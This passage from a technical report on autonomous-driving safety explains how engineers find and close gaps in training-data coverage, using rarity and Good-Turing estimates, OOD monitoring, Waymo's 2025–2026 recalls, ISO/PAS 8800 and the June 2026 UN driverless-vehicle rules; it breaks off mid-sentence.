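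Engineers can also rank scenes using written descriptions. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) uses a language model to extract scene elements from text annotations and gives each element a rarity score called inverse document frequency. The usual formula is ln(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the total number of scenes and *n* is the number that contain the element. An element in half of all scenes scores 0.7, and one that appears in 10 of 100,000 scenes scores 9.2. To find gaps, engineers should count how many training scenes contain each element, then use those counts to score the fleet's scenes. Elements that are missing from the training set (*n* = 0) then rank first.

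*WOD-E2E* (2025) describes how Waymo combined rules with multimodal language models to find rare events in logs covering millions of miles. The rules sort scenes into 11 categories, such as construction, cyclists and foreign objects, using software-generated labels for detected objects and their tracks. These rules can't find an animal that the software failed to detect, which is a good reason to search the embeddings as well.

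### Takeovers, help requests and shadow mode

A disengagement is a moment when automated driving ends. In *DRARL*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed 2,843 disengagements in Beijing and Guangzhou in which a safety driver took over. Drivers sometimes take over for no particular reason, so the team wanted to separate these takeovers from failures of the driving policy, the network that chooses the car's actions.

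The program looks for a road user who did something the policy had rarely encountered in training. A prediction network, trained on the policy's past experience, generates 1,000 possible positions for each road user one second ahead. If the position the road user reached has a probability below 0.01%, the program marks that state as out-of-distribution (OOD). It works back from the takeover to find when the unusual behaviour began, for example when a pedestrian who should have waited sped up instead. If it finds no OOD state, it treats the takeover as casual.

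The program correctly found no cause in 92.5% of 2,400 casual cases, which were frames of normal driving that the team treated as takeovers. It also found none in 94.7% of 600 simulated cases where perception, not the policy, was at fault for missing rubbish on the road. Both figures measure how often the program avoids reporting a cause when there is none. The only evidence that it finds real causes is a few examples and the results of retraining.

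Zhou and colleagues are right not to retrain the policy on the rubbish cases. But perception may have overlooked the rubbish because its own training data contained none, so engineers should pass such clips to the perception team. If they discard the clips, they could miss that gap.

Requests for remote help are useful because an operator can record what caused the problem. But the car sends a request only when it detects a problem, so it won't send one if it confidently misjudges the gap in front of a motorcycle.

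In shadow mode, driving software runs on live sensor data without controlling the car. The car saves a clip when the software's plan differs from what the driver did. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (2026), a paper on collecting training data from vehicles, cites a 2022 patent document for the idea. Many differences are harmless, since a driver and a planner may choose different but equally safe gaps in traffic. Engineers can rank the differences by consequence, starting with plans that would have led to a collision. In a driverless car, the shadow software's plan can only be compared with that of the software in control. If both were trained on the same data, they may have the same gap in coverage and make the same mistake, in which case no clip is saved.

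### Estimating what nobody has seen

All these searches miss conditions that have not occurred yet. The Good–Turing estimator, used earlier to predict the share of scenes in new clusters, can also roughly estimate how often new scenario types will appear. If 40 scenario types each appeared exactly once in 100,000 independent encounters, about 40/100,000, or 0.04%, of future encounters will be of unseen types. *Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) explains why this works. If one encounter is removed from the sample, its type will be missing from the rest only if it appeared once. The share of such encounters therefore estimates how often the next encounter will be of a new type.

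A share of 0.04% is one encounter in 2,500. A car that has 20 encounters an hour will meet an unseen type about every 125 hours. A fleet of 1,000 such cars, each driving ten hours a day, will meet about 80 a day. The estimate doesn't show what these encounters will be or how dangerous they will be.

The count for a Good–Turing estimate has to come from a random fleet sample, not from a training set with oversampled rare events. Engineers can also use the fleet sample to measure directly what share of encounters has no match in the training data. They can then add a Good–Turing estimate for types that even the fleet sample lacks.

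Driving encounters are rarely independent, and this can make the Good–Turing estimate much too low. Pananjady and colleagues give the example of a sequence that, at each step, either picks a type at random from an enormous number of types, with probability *p*, or keeps its current type. If *p* is 1%, the average estimate is at most 1%, although more than three-quarters of future encounters will be of unseen types. The estimate is low because most types last for many steps once they occur, so hardly any appear only once.

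Their correction removes a whole window of neighbouring observations before checking whether an observation's type appears elsewhere. For driving, the window could be the entire trip. Suppose that, besides the 40 types seen once, another 160 types each appeared three times in a single trip and in no other. Then 40 + 160 × 3 = 520 encounters have a type that occurs in no other trip, and the estimate rises from 0.04% to 0.52%.

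The definition of a type matters at least as much. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) sorted 113,767 segments of simulated driving into classes. With one coarse set of classes, the data covered 97% and missed only one class. With the full classification, 3,702 classes had no segments. A developer could therefore get almost any estimate by merging or splitting types, and should fix the definition before counting. A single wrong label can also create a type that seems to occur once. With only 40 such types, a person can easily check every clip.

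Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the idea to types that are present but rare. Their measure is

*B*(*τ*) = Σ *P*(*x*) over all types *x* with fewer than *τ* examples,

where *P*(*x*) is the type's share of operation. They tested it on motion sensors that people wore and on hospital records, not on driving. When they split 14 activities first into 44 types and then into 78, the share below the threshold rose, although the data were the same. With an even finer definition, about 95% of the sensor data fell into types with fewer than five examples. They calculated *P*(*x*) from the counts themselves, which gives unseen types a share of zero, so these results leave out exactly the part that Good–Turing estimates.

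Even with perfect labels, small estimates are uncertain. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) gives a general error bound of order 1/√*n*. For 100,000 encounters, 1/√*n* is 0.32%, eight times the estimate of 0.04%. The actual error is often much smaller, but *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that without assumptions about the distribution, no estimator of the unseen share is guaranteed to have a small relative error, however large the sample.

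A more modest claim, that a dataset probably contains every scenario category above a given frequency, may be easier to defend. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) calculates how many scenarios a dataset needs to support this claim. Any single category that makes up at least 0.003% of independent scenarios has at least a 95% chance of appearing in a sample of 100,000, but rarer categories may well be missing.

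All these estimates go out of date when the roads change. If a city introduces delivery robots next spring, engineers can't use last year's sample to predict how often cars will meet them. They need to repeat the count after such changes and whenever the fleet enters a new city.

### Deciding what is wrong

Engineers need to find the cause of each candidate gap before trying to fix it, because the wrong fix can waste months. For example, collecting more snow clips won't help if the existing ones are mislabeled.

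| Diagnosis | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | The same car also gets high OOD scores on ordinary roads, or other cars pass the same place without an alarm | Repair the sensor and exclude its clips |
| Absent from training | Searches by label, text and embedding find no real example | Collect or simulate; restrict the ODD until the car passes a test |
| Wrongly labelled | People watch the matching clips and find wrong labels or bad driving | Relabel and retrain |
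| Present but rare | The correct examples come from only a few trips, and the car fails on new ones | Collect or simulate more, then retrain |
| Present but not learned | There are many varied, correct examples, but the car still fails | Change the training or the network; restrict the ODD if that doesn't help |

Checking the sensor first makes sense because a dirty lens can make any street look unlike the training data. The hardest diagnosis to establish is that the training data lacks a situation, since every search misses some clips. Using several kinds of search helps, provided they don't all depend on the same labels.

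To tell the last two diagnoses apart, engineers can run the car's network on the training clips. If it handles those but fails on new crossings, it probably needs more varied examples. If it fails on the training clips too, adding more similar clips is unlikely to help. The network may lack the capacity to learn the condition, or later fine-tuning may have erased what it had learned. Engineers can find out which by testing the version from before the fine-tuning.

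Whether to collect or simulate missing data depends on how often the condition occurs and how dangerous it is. Recording more night driving is easy, but near misses with cyclists are too dangerous to stage and should be simulated. *RoboTron-Sim* (2025) reports that nuScenes has about seven times as much daytime as night-time data, and uses simulation to add difficult scenes, such as driving in darkness, fog or heavy rain. Simulated clips can also have gaps, such as the missing cut-outs in the CARLA scenes.

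Restricting the ODD is the quickest remedy for a condition with a fixed location. For example, a robotaxi can start avoiding a street with a level crossing the same day the gap is found. But restricting the ODD can't prevent encounters with a loose horse, so that kind of gap needs training or a fallback.

### Confirming that a gap is closed

Suppose a developer adds 200 clips of closed level crossings to the training set. This fills the empty cell in the coverage record. If the clips also go into the monitor's reference set, the next closed crossing will have close neighbours there and a lower OOD score. Both changes would happen even if nobody retrained the network, so a fuller record and fewer alarms are not evidence that the car has learned to stop.

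Engineers should set a pass mark before retraining, then test how well the new network drives on crossings, days and trips that they did not use for training, tuning or finding the gap. Running the old and new networks on the same scenes shows whether retraining made the difference. If the old network failed at 20% of closed crossings, 14 independent successes in a row would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the new one fails less often than that. Showing a failure rate below 1% would take 299 successes in a row. Clips of the same crossing on the same morning are not independent, so twenty of them count as little more than one test.

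For each of two types of takeover, Zhou and colleagues retrained their policy on at most five of 100 reconstructed cases, then tested it on all 100.

| Training | Suddenly crossing pedestrian or cyclist: collided / passed | Sudden cut-in: collided / passed |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying the recorded takeovers | 45% / 55% | 42% / 58% |
| Varying the scene around the identified cause | 0% / 82% | 6% / 81% |

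The improvement is large, and replaying recordings wasn't enough. When the simulated scenes began at the takeover, the policy hardly improved, because the mistake had usually happened earlier. But the retrained policy got stuck in the remaining 18% and 13% of cases, while the policy trained on replays never got stuck. The team included milder versions, such as a pedestrian who speeds up only slightly, to check for excessive caution. The test set included the training cases, though, and all the tests took place in simulation, so the result is not yet evidence that the gaps are closed on the road.

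Engineers also have to repeat the tests for other conditions, because fine-tuning on new scenes can make a network forget old ones. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* selected 1,000 rare scenes to measure this forgetting. A newer version of a model can also be worse at some things. In the closed-loop simulations of *OpenLongTail* (2026), before any extra training, Alpamayo 1.5 collided in 33% of scenes with uncommon vehicles, compared with 50% for the earlier Alpamayo R1. With cyclists, it collided in every scene, while R1 collided in half. The round percentages suggest that each category had only a handful of scenes, so the differences could be due to chance, but an average over all conditions would have hidden them.

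## What robotaxi recalls in 2026 show about gaps found on the road

Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed recalls because its driverless taxis had handled four conditions badly: flooded roads, closed freeway lanes, stopped school buses and officers directing traffic by hand. A US recall is a manufacturer's formal notice of a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Recalled vehicles can sometimes stay on the road. Waymo owns its whole fleet, so it can carry out a recall by sending new software or by changing where and when the cars may drive.

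Waymo wrote the recall reports that NHTSA publishes, so they contain its own account of each fault, not the regulator's findings. Neither the reports nor the news coverage shows what Waymo's training data contained, so none of the four problems is a proven coverage gap. The answers below about whether an OOD score could have helped are inferences from what the cars did.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo restricted the fleet's operations the same day. Four days later, its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles.

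The restriction used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars off fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. Waymo also suspended its San Antonio service, and Transport Topics later reported that the cars were driving there again, but without customers. The recall report, submitted on 6 May, lists the final remedy as in development. In the Los Angeles Times article *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, the company says it is working on additional software safeguards.

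The April restriction may not have been enough. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* mentions that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. The restriction targeted higher-speed roads, so those cars may have been on slower streets it didn't cover.

The San Antonio car had already slowed for the hazard before it drove in, so the fault may lie in its decision rather than its perception. An OOD alarm that only slowed the car would have changed little, but one that made it stop could have helped if it came early enough. From 40 mph, a car braking at a gentle 3 m/s² on a wet road needs about 53 metres to stop. But a monitor that stops the car at every unfamiliar-looking puddle would strand it in ordinary rain. The danger depends largely on depth, and water 50 cm deep can produce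 much the same camera images and embeddings as water 5 cm deep. A rule against entering water of unknown depth would address the fault more directly.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that a Waymo engineering director said at the time that construction and police activity can be different on freeways. The company had therefore identified both conditions before its cars mishandled them.

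According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the first reported errors were in Phoenix, where Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had measures in place to improve the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and in June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

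Waymo said the cars may have entered the construction zones because they put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, because they failed to recognise the zones, or both. A passenger's account in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* fits either cause, since he remembered construction signs, flashing lights and the car speeding up. The remedy depends on the cause, because more recordings of construction zones wouldn't necessarily help a car that recognises a zone and enters it to avoid something else.

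The June software was meant to fix both faults. It improved recognition, gave construction zones a higher priority, and made the car slow down when it might be in one. Waymo also made more remote assistance available to cars that entered a zone. Every driverless car had the update by 29 June. Waymo says it began returning to freeways on 25 June, while Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) gives 29 July, starting in Phoenix. The earlier date may refer to driving without passengers.

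The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, three days after Waymo narrowed the system's operating scope.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, banned Waymo's driverless operations from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the DMV cited three cars that entered a construction zone on 5 November and a car that tried to pass police vehicles the next day. The police were conducting a traffic break, in which patrol cars weave across all the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back. According to Freedom Bunker,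 several officers had to block the Waymo car with their own vehicles before it stayed behind them.

Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and stopped commercial freeway rides in all five of its freeway markets. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, quotes the company as calling them "largely isolated incidents". The DMV called them recurring, which fits better with 24 reported entries in seven months. On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles for driving in closed lanes. At the end of the month, the only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways while the company worked on a software fix.

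An OOD score would probably not have helped a car that recognised the construction zone but gave it too little weight. It might have helped one that failed to recognise the zone, but not if the score used embeddings from the same network. If that network represents a gap between cones as an ordinary lane, the scene's embedding will resemble those from the training data. A score using embeddings from a separate image network would be more likely to flag the scene. For the planned closures in Phoenix, a current list of closed ramps would have been more reliable than either score.

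The traffic break is the case that an OOD alarm would most likely have caught. Few training clips probably show a car zigzagging across a whole freeway, so a score based on the movements of road users could well have risen. Slowing down would also have been the right response.

Twelve of the 13 spring entries happened on two days, possibly because several cars encountered the same closure. If so, alerting the whole fleet after the first entry could have prevented some of the others, even if no car had flagged the scene as unfamiliar.

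### School buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around one, as NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) recounts. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Waymo's own monitoring had also found a case on 22 September in which a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus, then drove on before the stop arm retracted.

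NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. Its cars are designed to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. With that release, the system sometimes classified a car waiting for a stopped bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path. Waymo installed corrected software between 5 and 17 November and then recalled 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

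The August release may not explain every case. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six incidents since May, three months before the release. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 20 violations by 5 December, including one after the corrective update.

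In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo finished the update. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

Both statements can be true if the later incidents were concentrated in the winter. The 12 citations that Waymo linked to the original fault came within about seven weeks. At that rate, 20 weeks of school would bring more than 30 citations, so 20 weeks without any would be good evidence of improvement. It would be weaker evidence if police and schools had become less likely to report violations. Citations also miss some cases, such as the one that Waymo found on 22 September. NHTSA still has to establish what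 caused the incidents that followed the update.

An OOD score based on the scene would probably not have caught this fault, because a stopped school bus looked the same before and after the August release. The car's response to the bus had changed, which is a change in model scope in the terms used earlier. Engineers could have looked for the change by running the old and new software on the same recorded or simulated bus stops. A separate rule that keeps the car stationary while the stop arm is out could also have prevented the mistake, if perception had detected the arm.

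### An officer directing traffic

The recall over manual traffic control followed a crash on 8 May 2026. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a car-enthusiast site's report on the filing, gives the most detailed account. The Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Cross-traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report, confirms that the car crashed after something temporarily hid the officer.

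Waymo sent out updated software between mid-September and 6 November. It filed the recall on 19 November, more than six months after the crash. This recall also covered 4,488 vehicles. The published accounts mention no operating restriction in the meantime. News reports after the filing describe no further crash of this kind, but give no test results for the new software.

The car had recognised the signal at first, so the fault may be that it did not retain the instruction. A human driver who loses sight of an officer behind a passing lorry assumes that the instruction to stop still applies. If Waymo's system based its decision mainly on current sensor data, it would have had no basis for continuing to wait.

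An OOD score for the current image would probably have been low when the car moved off, because a clear junction is an ordinary sight. The score might have been higher a few seconds earlier, when the officer was visible. But Cai and Koutsoukos accumulated evidence over only half a second to a second, so the window of a monitor like theirs could also have no longer included the officer. An early alarm would have helped only if it had started a lasting response, such as staying put until a remote operator had checked the junction. The car also needs to store the officer's instruction and obey it until the officer gives another or has clearly left.

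### How this fits with Waymo's safety record

Waymo claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries, Potter reports. NPR notes that independent analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the general claim that the cars are safer than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' own analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled last year, but the company had also put more cars on the road.

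These figures don't contradict the regulators' concerns. Waymo provides over half a million trips a week, so the 11 closed-lane entries of the autumn amount to about one in 260,000 trips of all kinds, which is rare enough to barely affect an average. Judging how well the cars handle closed lanes requires knowing how often they encountered one. Eleven entries in 1,100 encounters would be a failure rate of 1%, while 11 in 110,000 would be 0.01%. Waymo hasn't given the number of encounters in its public statements on the ban.

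Crash statistics also leave out cars that drive through construction zones without hitting anyone, so they may show no problem until a car hits a worker. Counting how often cars enter closed lanes gives an earlier warning, which is also why engineers count near misses.

Waymo's safety chief told KSAT that the November 2025 update had made the company's cars better than human drivers around school buses (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). He gave no figures, and NHTSA's new inquiry will assess whether the update was adequate.

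### Restricting the ODD in practice

A restriction works only if the car, or the people who dispatch it, can recognise the excluded condition. A car that doesn't recognise a closed lane can't follow a rule to stay out of closed lanes, because it can't detect that it has left its ODD. Waymo and the DMV therefore had to exclude every freeway, a much broader category that can be identified from a map.

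| Restriction | How to apply it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fast roads when floods are likely | Weather data and maps | Sudden floods, slower streets |
| Planned construction zones | A current list of closures | Emergency closures, cones in the wrong place |
| All freeways | A map | The same hazards on other roads |
| Areas around schools at bus times | A clock and a school calendar | School trips and late buses |
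| Junctions with an officer directing traffic | Reports from police or other cars | The first car to arrive |

Waymo restricted driving on flood-prone roads on the day of the San Antonio incident, while the final remedy was still in development when it submitted its report more than two weeks later. But a narrow restriction can easily leave part of the problem in place, as may have happened with the flooded streets in May. According to CBS News, the DMV said the freeway incidents in November happened despite an earlier restriction and corrective measures.

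Restrictions also reduce the company's business, so it has a reason to prefer narrow ones. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, a total of more than eight hours a day that includes both rush hours. The district's police chief told CNN that Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and declined, Wilkins reports in *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*. A ban limited to streets on bus routes might have been easier for Waymo to accept, but its cars would still have met buses that left those routes.

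Keeping robotaxis off one type of road moves their driving to others. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* points out that losing freeways could change the routes, length and cost of trips. Cars that stay on city streets are also likely to meet more school buses and more officers at junctions. Before restricting the ODD, engineers should check how the car performs on the roads it will use instead.

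A restriction can also keep engineers from collecting the data they need to fix the problem. Waymo avoids this by continuing to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. A specialist can keep the car out of a closed lane while it records the scene, and engineers can compare what the software planned with what the specialist did.

The hardest decision is when to lift the restriction. Waymo's cars began returning to freeways about five weeks after the May incidents, and by October they were entering closed lanes again. The DMV now requires evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, but its published statement doesn't set a passing standard. Using the earlier calculation for level crossings, Waymo would need about 3,000 independent successes in a row to show that its cars fail at fewer than one closed lane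 in 1,000. It could get most of these from simulation and staged closures.

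## Judging whether the work has been done

An assessor usually learns about a developer's training data and monitor only from documents the developer wrote. Developers often present these documents as a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market.

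A safety case starts with a claim, such as "the car stops at closed level crossings in this district". The evidence might be 200 training clips of closed crossings and a set of test results. The argument is the reason this evidence supports the claim, for instance that the tests used crossings the car had never trained on.

The evidence can be false, for example if half of the clips turn out to show open barriers. Even accurate evidence may not support the claim, since 200 correct clips don't show that the car has learned to stop. Arguments also rest on assumptions that are easy to overlook, such as that simulated barriers look enough like real ones.

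A good safety case also includes the conditions that would prove it wrong. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Perren, Balcombe and colleagues, 2022) proposed to the UK's Department for Transport a scheme in which manufacturers would have to name the monitoring they need to check their own safety arguments, in addition to the regulator's minimum. They would also have to tell the regulator immediately if an event invalidated the safety case. The proposal covers only shuttles and pods that travel at up to 20 mph, but the idea does not depend on speed.

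### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks of a dataset

ISO/PAS 8800 is a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. Abbaspour and colleagues explain how to apply it to datasets. They work for Qualcomm, a supplier to the car industry, so they have an interest in requirements that a supplier can meet.

By their account, developers should manage a dataset through a life cycle, much as they would a safety-critical part. They derive requirements for the data from the system's safety requirements and its ODD, then design, build, check and maintain the dataset. To check it, they first verify whether it meets its written requirements, then validate whether it suits its intended use. A dataset can pass verification and still be inadequate if the requirements were poor.

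The specification lists nine properties: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Completeness, the closest to coverage, means that the data cover the defined inputs, including dangerous scenarios and plausible disturbances. Independence means that no information leaks between the training and test sets, as it does when neighbouring video frames end up in both. Temporality concerns how the data age.

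Developers also have to analyse what could go wrong with the data. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each requirement to identify possible faults. For closed level crossings, these faults could include no clips at night, fewer clips from single-track lines, and clips with the wrong barrier position. An assessor can use the same method to decide which conditions to ask about.

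Abbaspour and colleagues turn all this into sample requirements with pass and fail tests. One requirement is at least 10,000 images for training and validation, all of them annotated, so a set of 11,000 images fails if people have annotated only 9,500. Another is that objects hide no more than 70% of any annotated pedestrian, so a pedestrian who is 70.0% hidden passes and one who is 70.1% hidden fails.

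Software can run these tests automatically, but they are weak evidence of coverage. A camera that records ten images a second collects 10,000 in about 17 minutes, so a single drive could meet the first requirement. Abbaspour and colleagues want reviewers to ensure that the number is statistically adequate for the ODD, but they don't show how to calculate an adequate number. The second requirement sets only an upper limit on occlusion, which a dataset would meet if every pedestrian stood in full view. The limit may exclude unreliable labels, but it also excludes the pedestrians who are hardest to see. A coverage requirement would set a minimum number of clips and trips for each level of occlusion, including those above 70%.

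The recommended monitoring for drift has two parts. While the car drives, software can compare live embeddings with stored ones, watch for changes in the network's confidence, and run an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector. Once people have labelled some of the new scenes, engineers can measure accuracy separately for each type of scenario. Developers have to choose the thresholds, so an assessor should ask how they chose them.

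Abbaspour and colleagues also looked for evidence of the nine properties in the published descriptions of well-known datasets. The descriptions of KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset all gave explicit evidence of correctness and traceability, but only partial evidence of completeness and representativeness. That is unsurprising, since researchers use these datasets mainly to compare algorithms, but it means a developer can't establish coverage just by citing one of them.

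### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle regulations, WP.29, adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. One version, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve vehicle types and recognise each other's approvals. The other, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is a common text for countries to take into their own law.

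Regulation No. 185 can't take effect before late January 2027. According to a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months of 30 July 2026. Press reports had expected the rules to enter into force in about a month. The global regulation needs a further step in each country. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), governments are expected to start bringing all or part of it into their national rules, and can notify the forum if they can't.

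The rules have four elements that matter for training coverage and monitoring:

- The manufacturer needs a safety management system, meaning company-wide procedures for finding and controlling risks, which auditors check.
- It has to present a safety case showing that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk.
- It has to monitor the cars in service and report on their safety.
- Each car needs a data storage system that, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* puts it, keeps safety-relevant data available for oversight.

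The driving system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks vehicle rules, a co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks.

The published summaries of the rules don't mention training data or a duty to compare it with data from operation, but they are short and could easily omit a single clause. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2025) lists, among the drafting papers for the global regulation, a clarification of a statement on the use of artificial intelligence. An assessor should therefore check the legal text. GlobalAutoRegs notes that the text of Regulation No. 185 consists of document WP.29/2026/137 and the late changes in WP.29-199-07.

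Guidance is unlikely to fill any gap. A draft guidance document explains the safety case and the other requirements, but GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) says it introduces no new obligations. Regulators were also still working out how to assess the existing requirements in September 2026, when a UK paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs identified some requirements in Regulation No. 185 that had no matching assessment provision.

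Even without an explicit duty, an assessor can demand evidence about training data whenever the safety case relies on that data. For example, if a developer argues that the car is safe in a district because it learned from driving there, the assessor can demand the record of how the training data covers that district.

Test results show how a car handles new scenes only if the test scenes are new, so even a developer who relies on test results alone needs someone to compare those scenes with the training data. Abbaspour and colleagues cite a study of the nuScenes and Argoverse 2 datasets, whose training and test sets often revisit the same places. When researchers separated the sets by location, systems that draw maps from sensor data performed significantly worse.

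End-to-end systems may eventually get rules of their own. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the drafting group identify the problems these systems raise, such as limited visibility into their decisions and the difficulty of finding the cause of an accident, before considering amendments. The group's draft proposals are due by January 2029, so assessors will probably have to rely on the general safety case for some years.

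### The evidence to request

An assessor should ask for the following items in order, because each depends on the ones before it. A fleet comparison, for example, means little if the coverage record leaves out half of the training data.

| Evidence | What it should contain | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Coverage record | Clips and separate trips for each condition in the ODD, with sources, dates, sensors and labelling errors | Only totals are given, or pretraining data are missing without explanation |
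| 2. Fleet comparison | Conditions absent from training, then the ratio of operating to training share for the rest | A single distance, or a fleet sample made up of hard-braking clips |
| 3. Monitor settings | Thresholds, false alarm rates for each condition, and alarms per hour on whole drives | One average false alarm rate |
| 4. Link between alarms and failures | Failures caught and missed, needless alarms, and warning times, on conditions kept out of training | Results only for recognising novel scenes |
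| 5. Gap log | The cause, remedy and closure test for each gap, and any restriction while it remains open | Gaps marked as closed because someone added clips |
| 6. Triggers for repeating the work | Named events, the analyses each one requires, and who is responsible | A promise of "regular review" |

For the fleet comparison, the recordings that the UN rules require may not be enough, because "safety-relevant" data could leave out most ordinary driving.

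For the fourth item, the developer should show that the monitor provides useful information beyond simple measurements. A European Commission paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs reports tests of such measurements on data from SHRP2, the US study of ordinary drivers, including 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 88.3%, and time to collision reached 83.2%. An OOD monitor with a lower AUROC could still be useful if it warned earlier, before another vehicle came close, but the developer would need to show this on the same drives.

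The gap log is the easiest item to make look better than it is, because nobody can see which gaps were left out. An assessor can test it by picking ten recent takeovers, help requests or police reports and looking for each one in the log. If an incident isn't there, someone should be able to explain why. If a fleet has just entered a new city and its log has no open gaps, the search was probably too weak.

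### When to repeat the analysis

A WP.29 paper on AI, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats every retrained model as a new version of the system. Manufacturers have to validate, verify and assess it again before sending it to cars as a software update. Which analyses they have to repeat depends on what changed.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained driving network | Monitor thresholds, the link between alarms and failures, and every closure test |
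| New clips in the monitor's reference set only | Thresholds and the link between alarms and failures |
| New city, or the end of a restriction | Coverage for the added conditions, the fleet comparison, alarm rates and driving tests there |
| New camera or other sensor | All six items |
| New season or major roadworks | The fleet comparison, then tests for any new condition |

The closure tests belong in the first row even if the training data haven't changed, because an update can alter the car's response to a familiar scene, as in the Waymo recall over school buses.

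Repeating everything at each update is expensive for a developer who retrains often. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed that regulators instead assess an "AI management system" covering a company's procedures for data, model development, testing and monitoring. GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the proposal lists avoiding the re-approval of model updates as an advantage. The proposal would also usefully bring the data life cycle under regulatory oversight. But an audit of procedures shows only that a company has a way of testing its networks, not that the latest network passed. Regulators could let developers release updates without a new approval if they file the results of an agreed set of tests each time.

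### Rewriting a weak claim

A developer's safety case might include the sentence "Our system was trained on millions of miles of driving." Such large figures are common. Abbaspour and colleagues report that Tesla's data engine had taken in over 9 billion miles of supervised driving by early 2026, and that the company was aiming for 10 billion to achieve safe unsupervised driving.

Mileage is a poor measure of coverage because a million miles of motorway may not contain a single level crossing. Developers also select clips from what their fleets record, so the distance collected can be far greater than the distance used for training. The larger problem is that nothing the car does on the road could contradict the claim that its system trained on millions of miles. The claim would still be true if the car drove through a closed level crossing barrier.

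An invented replacement for one condition might read:

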